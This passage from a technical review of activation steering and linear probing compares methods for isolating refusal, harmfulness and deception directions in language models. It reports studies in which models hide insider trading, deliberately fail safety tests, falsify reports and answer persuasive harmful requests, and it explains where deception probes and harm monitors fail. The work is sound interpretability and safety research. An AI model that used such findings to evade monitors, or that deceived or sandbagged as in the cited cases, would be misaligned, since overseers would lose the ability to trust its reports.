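In a separate comparison using only the final layer, projection onto the Fisher direction beat a logistic probe by 0.2 to 1.9 points in four models. Both methods use the same labels, so the result supports careful covariance estimation for supervised reading but isn't evidence for methods that leave the foreground unlabelled.

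### Fisher directions for steering towards correct reasoning

In *Search for Truth from Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered with Fisher directions to help a model solve mathematical problems, and had better results than Razdan and Balamurugan. They stopped the model after a sentence where it seemed uncertain and had it finish the solution several times. They labelled the sentence's activations "truth" if every attempt reached the right answer and "fallacy" if every attempt failed, and discarded mixed cases.

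They found the attention heads whose outputs best predicted these labels, sorted the examples into clusters that might correspond to different kinds of reasoning, and computed a Fisher direction w for each cluster. The strength of the push depends on the current activation h:

strength = α × tanh(max(0, (m − w·h) / s))

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of w·h over the "truth" examples. An activation gets no push if its w·h is at or above m, and a push close to α if its w·h is far below m.

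Wang and colleagues replaced the Fisher direction with the difference of means in one model, Qwen3 1.7B, and kept the rest of the procedure the same.

| Share of problems solved | No steering | Difference of means | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.6% | 81.5% | 82.9% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 69.2% | 72.6% | 74.8% |
| AMC23 (competition mathematics) | 40.0% | 42.5% | 47.5% |
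| HumanEval+ (programming) | 65.2% | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 50.3% | 52.9% | 54.5% |

Fisher was ahead on all five sets, although some gaps are small in absolute terms. The difference is two of 40 problems on AMC23 and 11 of 500 on MATH500.

The comparison also combines two uses of the direction, which determines both which way to push and how hard. Setting the strength is a reading task, at which Fisher is expected to do well. Wang and colleagues found that with the difference of means, activations from correct reasoning were pushed 39% as hard as those from faulty reasoning, and that Fisher reduced this unwanted interference. The gain in accuracy could therefore come entirely from better decisions about when to intervene. Pushing along the difference of means, with the strength set by Fisher's direction, would test this.

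The result may also be better because a single attention head's output has far fewer entries than a full activation, which makes its covariance much easier to estimate.

### How close the targets come to refusal, deception and evaluation awareness

| Study | What it looked for | Refusal | Deception | Evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xenos and colleagues | Concepts, personality, emotions, truthful answers | No | No | No |
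| Razdan and Balamurugan | Seven traits | No | No | No |
| Ye and colleagues | Everyday things, styles, refusal, nonsense | Yes | No | No |
| Mohammad and Bayazıt | Harmful requests | Side test only | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Reasoning that ends in a correct answer | No | No | No |

Ye and colleagues instructed the model to refuse everything, including questions about chocolate cake, and then tested whether the vector made it refuse other harmless questions. A direction that causes such refusals may not be the one the model uses to refuse dangerous requests.

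Several targets look related to deception but lack its central feature, which is that the model represents one thing as true and tells the user another. Wang and colleagues' "truth" means that a line of reasoning will end in the right answer, and a model can reason badly while still reporting what it represents as true. The false answers in Ye and colleagues' experiments come closer, because the model presumably represents "grass is purple" as false, but it is following an open instruction to answer incorrectly.

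The TruthfulQA score multiplies the percentage of true answers by the percentage of informative ones. Asked who really collects the baby teeth placed under a pillow, the unsteered Qwen3 8B replied "I have no comment", which counts as true but uninformative. With contrastive covariance steering, it said that some people believe fairies collect them, but that this is a myth. The steered answer is better, but steering made the model more forthcoming without correcting a falsehood, so a higher TruthfulQA score doesn't by itself show that the method found a direction for honesty.

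## Can a background contrast separate refusal from harmful content?

In 2024, interpretability researchers reported that a difference of means captures refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They averaged the activations on a set of harmful instructions and subtracted the average on a set of harmless ones. Adding the resulting vector made the models refuse harmless requests, and further interventions showed that the models' refusals of harmful requests depended on the same direction. Difference of means is therefore a strong baseline for any contrastive method of finding refusal.

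It is less clear what the direction represents. The harmful and harmless instructions usually come from separate collections, which differ in topic, tone and wording. One set is also harmful, and the model refuses that same set. If each of these differences adds its own vector, the difference of means is

d = refusal + harmfulness + topic and wording

Steering with d can work because of the refusal term alone, so successful steering doesn't show that the other terms are small.

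### Wording and topic

An informal blog post, *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger*, shows how much wording can matter. It builds a direction from pairs of phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", in nine models with 82 million to 8 billion parameters. The test sentences were commands or statements about harmful or neutral things, such as bombs and candles. Whether a sentence was a command or a statement affected its score about eight times as much as whether its content was harmful (0.638 against 0.083 on a standard measure of explained variance).

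The post's title overstates its result, because the post tests its own phrase-based direction rather than the one from 2024. Both prompt sets used to find the 2024 direction consist of instructions, so the contrast between commands and statements probably contributes little to it. A second direction in the post, the first principal component of the differences between harmful and neutral commands, also tracked sentence form and varied little with content. The post suggests that harmfulness may therefore not be linear, but standard PCA centres the differences, so it can miss a harmfulness shift that all the pairs share. Averaging the differences would have been a fairer test.

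Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, controlled the wording by building pairs from shared templates. One pair asks for tutorials on picking a lock and on drafting a meal plan. They computed one direction from 64 such pairs in Qwen3 4B and another from separately collected prompts, then steered the model with each, using vectors of equal length. The template pairs gave the larger effect for refusal and for two other reasons to withhold an answer, when a question is ambiguous or about something fictional. The test prompts came from the same templates, which may have favoured this method.

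The lock and the meal plan still differ in topic, but also matching topics may not help. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (Petrov, 2026) reports that topic-matched backgrounds gave weaker directions in one small model.

Templates also can't separate harmfulness from refusal if the model refuses all the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones. Without steering, Qwen3 4B refused every harmful request in the test set and very few of the harmless ones, so the two properties almost always changed together.

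### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse requests that are incomplete, impossible or unsuitable for a machine. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes a difference of means for each of eleven categories in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each category had at least 32 prompts that the model should decline and an equal number of ordinary prompts.

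Many of the directions were far apart. The directions for general safety and incomplete requests had a cosine similarity of only 0.13, although those for hate speech and help with crimes had one of 0.92. Another category compared harmless requests that sound dangerous with plainly harmless ones. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.63 with the general safety direction, so a large part of the safety direction appears even when no request is harmful. That shared part could represent refusal or a response to alarming words.

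Joad and colleagues then steered the models with each direction on 200 prompts, with 50 each of refused harmful, answered harmful, refused harmless and answered harmless requests. Refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one counted as correct, so the unsteered models scored exactly 50%. Strong steering with any of the directions made Gemma refuse 98 to 100% of the harmful requests, but also 88 to 100% of the harmless ones. Accuracy never rose above 55% for Gemma or 52% for Llama.

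The directions mainly changed the style of the refusal. Steering with the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while the direction for requests that treat the model as human produced reminders that it is a machine.

Geometry explains how different directions can have the same main effect. Suppose one direction s controls whether the model refuses. Pushing an activation by α along another direction v moves it by α(v·s) along s. If the cosine between v and s is 0.5, doubling α along v moves the activation as far along s as steering by the original α along s itself. Strong steering can therefore hide large differences between directions. Consistent with this, Joad and colleagues found that most of the non-safety directions took effect more gradually.

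Their sparse autoencoder results also suggest a shared component. When they listed the 1,000 features most associated with refusal in each of the eleven categories, between 421 and 591 features appeared in every list, depending on the layer.

### How many dimensions refusal needs

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (October 2026), Wang, Miehling and colleagues tested whether more directions give better control. They call a behaviour one-dimensional if a single direction can reliably both produce and suppress it, and extra directions add little. They compared subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, for refusals that come from safety training and those that come from an instruction to decline everything.

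Safety refusal was one-dimensional in both models, but even five directions failed to control refusal on instruction reliably. Suppression remained ineffective in Llama and damaged the text in Qwen. The safety subspace also did little to suppress refusals on instruction, which suggests that the two kinds of refusal depend on partly different directions. This is consistent with the results for the eleven categories, where many directions could produce refusals, because a direction can produce a behaviour without the behaviour depending on it.

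The comparison between one and five dimensions is weakened by a difference in where Wang and colleagues read the activations. They read them at the end of the prompt for safety refusal, but at the end of a finished answer for refusal on instruction. Activations from the end of the answer worked poorly in the matched-prompt experiments described earlier. Refusal on instruction might need fewer directions if they read the activations before the answer.

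Wang and colleagues' choice of methods also provides a small test of centring. They extracted directions from paired differences in three ways: clustering, which with one cluster gives the difference of means; PCA; and singular value decomposition, which here amounts to PCA without centring. Directions from all three methods controlled safety refusal in Qwen. In Llama, they list only clustering and singular value decomposition, which don't centre the differences, as effective. We would expect this if safety refusal is mostly a shift that all harmful prompts share, because centring subtracts that shift.

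Iterative nullspace projection is another way to find several directions. A researcher trains a linear classifier to separate two groups, discards the direction it used, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction*, compared this method with the difference of means in five open chat models, using the resulting subspace in two ways. Moving activations to a region between the harmful and harmless clusters consistently affected refusal less than the difference of means did. Moving them into the opposite cluster was competitive with the difference of means. A few leading directions gave most of the effect while barely changing the models' fluency.

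Rocchetti and Ferrara suggest that a model may represent the absence of a concept differently from its opposite. In steering, the extra directions gave more control over the size of the effect but did not clearly increase it. They may matter more for differences between kinds of harm. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) used the same method to find 22 directions for a refusing persona, and the number that mattered varied with the category of harm.

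### Reading harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, offer the most direct evidence that harmfulness and refusal have different directions. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the markers that the chat format adds after the instruction.

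They first located the clusters of refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, then checked which cluster was closer to the exceptions, meaning harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. At the end of the instruction, the exceptions lay closer to the cluster that matched their harmfulness, but at the end of the prompt, they lay closer to the cluster that received the same response. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1.

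The low cosine is weak evidence by itself, because activations at different tokens differ for many reasons. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge another explanation for the clusters at the end of the prompt. The model might refuse a harmless request because it has misclassified the request as harmful, in which case the activations would still track harmfulness.

They therefore separated harmfulness from refusal by experiment. After each request, they asked "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise, so that a word of refusal meant the request was safe. For a request about baking a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a harmful request, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which denies the harm. The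 refusal direction seems to promote words of refusal whatever they mean in context.

*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes a similar result in a reasoning model that had to classify requests. Steering against compliance made the model decline the task, while steering against perceived harmfulness made it call the request safe.

Zhao and colleagues also built a detector from the harmfulness clusters. It was 75% accurate on harmful requests that used persuasion to bypass Qwen2's refusals, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. This suggests that a model can internally represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

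A later comparison, *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), casts doubt on how useful this is. It evaluated 38 detectors on reworded requests, using the model's own refusals as the baseline at a matched false-alarm rate. Every detector that beat the baseline was coupled to the model's decision to refuse. Each of three models also answered between 366 and 568 persuasive harmful requests that both the harmfulness detector and Llama Guard 3 missed. Harmfulness may still have its own direction, but detecting it independently of refusal has yet to show a practical advantage.

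This separation comes from the choice of token position, not from the background. *HARC* (2026), which reuses the method, computes both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and changes only the token position. A better background could separate refusal from harmful content at a single token, which would show whether the difference depends on position.

### Crossing harmfulness with refusal

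Crossing refusal with harmful content requires four groups of prompts: refused harmful, answered harmful, refused harmless and answered harmless. Different comparisons between these groups isolate different things.

| Comparison | Held constant | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful minus answered harmless | Neither property | Harmfulness and refusal |
| Refused harmful minus answered harmful | Harmfulness | Refusal |
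| Refused harmless minus answered harmless | Harmlessness | Refusal |
| Answered harmful minus answered harmless | Answering | Harmfulness |
| Refused harmful minus refused harmless | Refusing | Harmfulness |

Suppose harmfulness adds 3 on one axis and refusal adds 4 on another. The usual comparison, in the top row, gives (3, 4), which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the refusal direction. Both refusal comparisons give (0, 4), and both harmfulness comparisons give (3, 0). In a real model, the two refusal comparisons might give different results, which would mean that the model represents refusing a harmful request differently from refusing a harmless one.

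Contrastive PCA could use the same groups with a mixed foreground, as described earlier. The foreground for finding refusal would be harmful requests, about half of which the model refuses, and the background would be harmless requests that it answers. Every foreground request is harmful, so centring removes harmfulness and leaves the variation in refusal. The foreground for finding harmfulness would be requests the model answers, half of them harmful, and the background would stay the same.

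A foreground of refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones would not work, because it would give the same mixed direction, (3, 4), as the usual difference of means.

The main difficulty with the crossed design is that the refused and answered groups depend on how the model responds. The harmful requests it answers are probably milder, or phrased less directly, than those it refuses, and the harmless requests it refuses often contain alarming words. A difference between refused and answered requests could therefore reflect severity or wording, so researchers would need to match the groups on both.

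A fixed model computes the same activation at the end of an identical prompt each time. Comparing a run where the model happens to refuse with one where it happens to answer the same prompt would therefore hold the text constant, but the activations would differ only after the model has started its reply, when they also reflect the words it has already written.

### Before and after safety training

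Researchers can avoid this problem by giving identical prompts to a model before and after safety training, with the trained model as the foreground and the earlier version as the background. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, measured on the first few tokens of random text, can reveal what it was fine-tuned on.

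Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, used this approach on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the model to refuse harmful requests disguised by various known tricks while still answering harmless ones. Its average harmfulness score fell from 0.65 to 0.05. For each layer, they then fitted a linear description of the change:

activation after training ≈ W × (activation before training) + b

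If training changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I and b would be zero. Pan and colleagues took the main directions of W − I. These directions leave out a shift common to all prompts because b absorbs it. Contrastive PCA also leaves out such a shift. A shift that occurs only on harmful prompts can remain, since the training set contained both harmful and harmless prompts.

One dominant direction predicted refusal in the later layers with high accuracy. Several smaller directions responded to features of the disguises. One responded to words such as "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and another to the name ChatGPT in a role-play prompt. The ordinary main directions of the trained model's activations did not predict refusal, so comparing the model with its earlier version helped.

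The direction from the background contrast predicted refusal about as well as a labelled direction in the later layers, but less well in the early ones. Pan and colleagues suggest that the labelled direction picks up early signs of harmfulness. They came closer to its accuracy by searching the first 100 directions at each layer for the best predictor, but that search used the labels too.

This contrast could in principle separate refusal from harmfulness. Pan and colleagues argue that safety training need not change an ability the model already had, such as recognising toxic content, so that ability may be absent from the shift. But their starting model had already received safety training, so the contrast captures what it then learned about refusing disguised requests and would miss much of the refusal it had learned earlier. Even starting from a base model might not capture all of the refusal,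 since Joad and colleagues cite evidence that base models already refuse some requests.

### The chat format as a confound

Prompt format also confounds before-and-after comparisons, because researchers usually give the trained model prompts in a chat format and the base model plain text. In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) measured this effect in three model families with 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests. Using the chat format for both versions reduced the number of directions needed to describe the activation shift by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9.

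To find the refusal direction, Nakamura also had to subtract the average shift on harmless requests. To see why, suppose harmful requests lie 4 higher than harmless ones on a topic axis in both versions of the model. Training adds 4 on the refusal axis only for harmful requests, and the chat format adds 10 on a third axis for every request.

| Contrast | Topic | Refusal | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
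| Trained model, harmful minus harmless | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Harmful requests, after minus before | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| The same, minus the change on harmless requests | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The usual difference of means removes the format but not the topic, and the before-and-after difference removes only the topic. Subtracting the change on harmless requests from the change on harmful ones removes both, a method economists call difference-in-differences.

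Nakamura compared the top direction of each before-and-after contrast with the usual refusal direction, the difference of means in the trained model. These are the cosines, averaged over layers:

| Contrast | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After minus before, different formats | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| After minus before, same format | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Difference-in-differences | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

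The improvement shows that a shift common to harmful and harmless requests had dominated the simpler contrasts. But a cosine of 1 with the usual refusal direction isn't necessarily ideal, because that direction may also contain information about topic. In the invented example, the pure refusal direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the usual one. Qwen's 0.50 could mean that the new contrast failed to find refusal, or that it removed a large confound. To tell which, we would need to test both directions on the four crossed groups.

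Nakamura also found that the size of a direction is a poor guide to its importance. In the same-format contrast, removing the largest direction lowered Llama's refusal rate from 97% to 84%, while removing the second-largest gave a rate of 99%.

### What a variance contrast could add

These results suggest that contrastive PCA would add little to the search for the main refusal direction, because most of the relevant signal is a shift in the mean. In Nakamura's same-format contrast, 12 to 17 directions accounted for 95% of the squared size of the shift. Centring removed a single large component and left variation spread over many directions, so the number rose to between 76 and 80. Harmless requests shared part of the removed component, but the difference-in-differences recovered refusal by subtracting their average, without using the background covariance.

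The crossed design would also leave fewer prompts for estimating covariances. Well-trained models seldom refuse harmless requests or answer harmful ones, so two of the four groups are hard to fill. Fifty prompts per group, as in the test set for the eleven categories, are enough for a rough estimate of the mean but far too few to estimate the covariance of 4,096 numbers. Refusal is easy to label by running the model and checking whether it answers, and with those labels it is simpler to take a difference of means within the harmful requests.

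Covariance may still help with detection, as it did slightly in the layer-by-layer study described earlier, though that study measured harmfulness and not refusal.

The case for contrastive PCA is stronger where labels are missing. A difference of means over all refusals averages together the different reasons for refusing, while the smaller directions that Pan and colleagues found correspond to features nobody had labelled. Using refused requests as the foreground and answered requests on the same topics as the background might reveal subgroups of refusals. This resembles the search for disease subtypes in genomics and would need the same checks with shuffled labels and new data.

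None of these studies ran contrastive PCA on the crossed groups. Researchers could test this directly with several hundred prompts per group, matched for topic and severity. They would compute the usual difference of means, the difference of means between refused and answered harmful requests, and a contrastive direction from a mixed foreground. They would then check whether each direction separates refused from answered requests among new harmful prompts, and again among new harmless ones. A direction that also separated answered harmful requests from answered harmless ones would still contain harmfulness or something correlated with it.

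## Can a background contrast separate deception from false statements and role-play?

Deception is harder to label than refusal. For example, "I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the model can answer the question. No published study appears to have tried contrastive PCA on deception, though it might suit this problem because it doesn't need labels for the foreground replies. Researchers have instead relied on probes and differences of means, which often respond to something that merely accompanies lying.

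### Falsehoods, lies and deception

Work on lie detection covers several properties that are easy to confuse.

| Property | Example | Does the model represent the statement as false? | Does it aim to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sentence | A model gets Australia's capital wrong and says "Sydney" | No | No |
| Statement represented as false | In a game of wrong answers, a model says "Sydney", though it normally says "Canberra" | Yes | No |
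| Instructed lie | An operator tells the model to convince a user that the capital is Sydney | Yes | Yes, on instruction |
| Role-play | A model plays a flat-earther and denies that the Earth is round | Disputed | No |
| Deception in pursuit of a goal | A trading agent hides an illegal tip from its manager | Usually | Yes |

The last row is the main concern for safety, and it need not involve a false statement, because omissions can also mislead. Most studies test for something broader. For example, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts any false statement that a model makes while believing it is false, whether or not it intends to deceive.

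Researchers usually establish what a model believes by asking it the same question when it has no reason to lie. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) sample five answers under an ordinary assistant prompt and treat a consistent answer as the model's default belief. They count any statement that contradicts this belief as a lie, even when the model is playing a character who would sincerely say it. Cooney and colleagues are more cautious about role-play, because a model might adopt the character's belief while playing it.

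Training on false statements creates a similar problem. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned to say it by reflex, without any underlying belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares such reflexes to a stick insect's camouflage.

### What one prompt pair changes

The best-known deception probe comes from a 2025 paper by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Its training set uses two instructions, which Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, reproduce:

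- "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world."
- "Pretend you are a deceptive person making statements about the world."

The same true statement follows each instruction, written into the model's reply without its last five words (for example, "The blue whale is the"). *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), which reuses the design, reports 306 such statements. A logistic probe learns to predict the preceding instruction from the activations on the unfinished statement.

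The training set therefore contains no lies. The probe is applied to the same words in both conditions, so it can't separate the conditions by detecting false sentences, and Apollo expected the remaining difference to reflect an intention to deceive. But the instruction also changes the character the model is playing, the expected tone, and whether the true ending would obey the instruction. Each of these changes occurs in every pair, so averaging over 306 facts doesn't remove them.

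Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of facts explained 2.5% and the layer 2.7%. They conclude that the probes detect intent rather than content, but the result is equally consistent with the probes detecting something else that changes with the instructions.

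Contrastive PCA wouldn't help with these pairs, because centring would remove most of a shift that the whole foreground shares.

### Good rankings and missed lies

Apollo tested its probes on Llama 3.3 70B in scenarios where the model deceives without a direct order to lie, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately failing a safety test. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probes' AUROC was above 0.96.

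Apollo also reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the released code set this threshold from individual token scores pooled across replies, not from each reply's average score. After they corrected the threshold, the share of deceptive replies caught on one dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

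A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most deception at a strict threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), which tests agents that use tools, a probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. Strict thresholds matter because deception is probably rare. If one reply in a hundred were deceptive, and a detector caught 73.2% of those replies and flagged 1% of the rest, more than half of its alarms would be false.

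Many false alarms come from the properties in the table above. Natarajan and colleagues found that the default probe often flagged harmless fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer about software faults in the 737 MAX when the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned models, reports frequent false alarms on sarcasm, on a "medieval peasant" who couldn't know the facts, and on requests to translate or recite someone else's deceptive line.

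Probes are also worse at detecting lies that come from training than lies that come from a prompt. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models with hidden behaviours, such as assuming that the user is female while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. They kept only replies where the model's written reasoning showed that it held the hidden belief. The median balanced accuracy of Apollo's probe (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the failure was due to a threshold that no longer fitted, as in the EEG experiments where signals drifted between sessions.

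### What became of truth directions

Research on detecting lies in language models grew out of earlier work on truth. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark showed that the difference between a model's mean activations on true and false statements gives a direction that could separate the two, for example on statements about which country a city is in. The direction also worked on some other topics, which suggested that models might have a general representation of truth.

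In later tests, such directions transferred better across topics than across kinds of lie. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of truth, including empirical facts, logic, and facts about fictional worlds. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one kind worked well on the others. But almost all of them failed (AUROC about 0.55) both when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise and when it was told to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement broke the instruction.

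A probe trained on all the settings did well on all of them, so a direction that covers several kinds of lie can exist even if training on a single kind doesn't find it. But such a direction may not control behaviour. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along the general direction slightly reduced its preference for correct answers, while steering along most of the narrower directions slightly increased it.

Ying and colleagues also made one of the few direct comparisons of methods, testing a difference of means, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis (which gives the Fisher direction). They chose logistic regression because it transferred best between kinds of truth. However, they compared the methods on true and false statements, not deception, and none of the methods used a separate background covariance.

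Covariance did help them predict which probes would transfer. They compared the weights w_A and w_B of two probes using

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

where Σ is the covariance of the test data. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%. Two deception directions with a low cosine may therefore still give nearly the same scores.

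### Lies with the same words as honest answers

Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark, tests transfer directly with 72,863 replies from four open models, in seven datasets that differ in why the model lies and what it lies about. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on a separate collection of lies and tested them on four of these datasets in Mistral Small 3.1 24B. The table shows AUROC at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The last column is a ceiling from a probe trained on half of each test dataset, using activations at a follow-up question about deception.

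| The lie | Difference of means | Logistic regression | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about the model | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous answer | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

Logistic regression scored 0.47 and the difference of means 0.41, averaged over two layers and all four datasets, compared with a ceiling of 0.93. The choice between the two formulas matters much less than whether the training lies resemble the test lies. Some labels are also doubtful. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the third kind of lie in Llama's replies, and its answer differed from the supposedly correct one in 34% of the replies labelled as lies.

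On the last dataset in the table, both methods tended to rank honest replies above lies. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents denying dangerous knowledge in the opposite way to a simple fabrication. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence for a simpler explanation based on wording. In this dataset, 125 of the 139 lies from Llama 3.3 70B deny knowing the answer, while few of its honest replies do. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge separates lies from honest replies with an AUROC of 0.916, without looking inside the model. Of the random directions tested, 2.5% had an AUROC above 0.926.

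Al Zami and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction by having the model play 12 deceptive and 13 honest characters, then subtracting one group's average activation from the other's. Because both groups involve role-play, its effect should largely cancel. The direction averaged 0.899 on five Liars' Bench datasets, compared with 0.778 for a logistic probe trained on instruction pairs at the same layer. It also beat the equivalent probe in Gemma and tied with it in Mistral, but scored only 0.441 in Qwen.

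Even where it worked, it may not have detected deception specifically. With the hazardous-knowledge dataset excluded, a direction built from sycophantic characters and their opposites, with no deceptive characters, transferred slightly better (0.936 against 0.917).

In the best test, every reply was the sentence "I do not know the answer," which was a lie in 78 cases and honest in 112. The role-play direction scored 0.721, but random directions scored as high as 0.733. Al Zami and colleagues then built a different direction from 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They wrote the same denials after both sets of questions and took the difference between the two sets' averages. This direction scored 0.793 on the same test.

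The second direction is still a difference of means, but its background holds the wording constant. It also beat random directions in Mistral and, narrowly, in Qwen, but not in Gemma, where only 34 lies were available. The questions differ between the two groups, so topic may explain some of the result. At a threshold that flags 1% of a dataset's own honest replies, none of the six detectors tested caught more than 47% of the lies on average in any model.

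### Obedience as a confound

Von Klinski and colleagues looked for specific confounds. They collected 8,916 replies from three models, half given as the ordinary assistant and half as one of 15 characters who deny well-known facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. At first, each reply followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. They then placed both the true and the false reply after the character's prompt.

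Another test set true answers against obedience. The model had to answer a simple sum in square brackets, and the correct answer came in the wrong kind of brackets while the wrong answer followed the format. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, no chat format | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
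| The same statements in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Apollo's honest and deceptive instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Statements plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probe built from Apollo's instructions performed worse than chance when both replies followed the same prompt. A probe trained on matched prompts, as in the fourth row, avoided this drop but was still subject to the obedience confound.

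The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe, which was also trained on questions where the system prompt demanded the wrong answer. The obedient reply to these questions was false, so truth and obedience no longer always went together in the training data. The probe's perfect score on the last test is unsurprising, since they designed the training data to remove that confound, but its score of 0.976 on unfamiliar characters is more impressive.

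This probe detects statements that contradict the model's default belief. It flags a flat-earther's claims by design and would probably also flag a fictional villain's, so it doesn't separate deception from role-play.

### What a contrastive background would need

For contrastive PCA, the foreground should mix deceptive and non-deceptive replies, such as those a trading agent might give when its manager asks about a suspicious trade. After centring, the foreground covariance still contains the term p(1 − p)δδᵀ, where p is the share of deceptive replies and δ is the shift that deception causes, as in the mixed-foreground case described earlier.

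Everything besides deception that varies in the foreground must also vary in the background. If the trading agent plays different characters in different prompts and the background is ordinary chat, role-play varies only in the foreground, and its direction could easily rank first. The background therefore needs the same characters in situations that give them no reason to deceive. It also needs honest mistakes, so that the effects of a wrong answer aren't mistaken for deception.

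Fiction and openly false answers do a different job, because a deceptive reply usually contains something the model represents as false. Suppose deception moves an activation by 3 on an axis for represented falsehood and by 4 on an axis for the aim to mislead, with noise of variance 1 on each. Half the foreground replies are deceptive. A background of honest replies gives the direction (3, 4), which has a cosine of 0.80 with the second axis. If half the background replies are instead openly false, as in a game of wrong answers, falsehood varies there too:

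| Background and method | Cosine with the aim to mislead |
|---|---|
| Honest replies only, any method | 0.80 |
| Half openly false, contrastive PCA with γ = 1 | 0.88 |
| Half openly false, contrastive PCA with γ = 2 | 0.93 |
| Half openly false, variance ratio | 0.98 |

The better background helps, but contrastive PCA at γ = 1 still leaves much of the falsehood axis in the result because it subtracts the variance on that axis without removing the covariance between falsehood and deception in the foreground.

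Characters who deceive other characters in a story are harder to handle. The role-play direction from Al Zami and colleagues came from such characters and ranked real lies well in Llama, so acted and real deception may share a direction. If half the background replies contained acted deception with the same shift δ, subtracting at γ = 1 would cancel the signal completely. If a tenth did, 64% of the signal would remain. Leaving these stories out of the background keeps the signal, but the detector would also respond to acted deception. If the model represents acted and real deception in the same way, no choice of background can separate them.

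Deception may also not have enough variance to stand out. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on deliberate underperformance. Probes on the full activations had an AUROC of 0.606. They raised this to about 0.83 with around 14 components, chosen from the first 100 principal components for how well they worked on labelled examples of the test type. The same number of highest-variance components did far worse.

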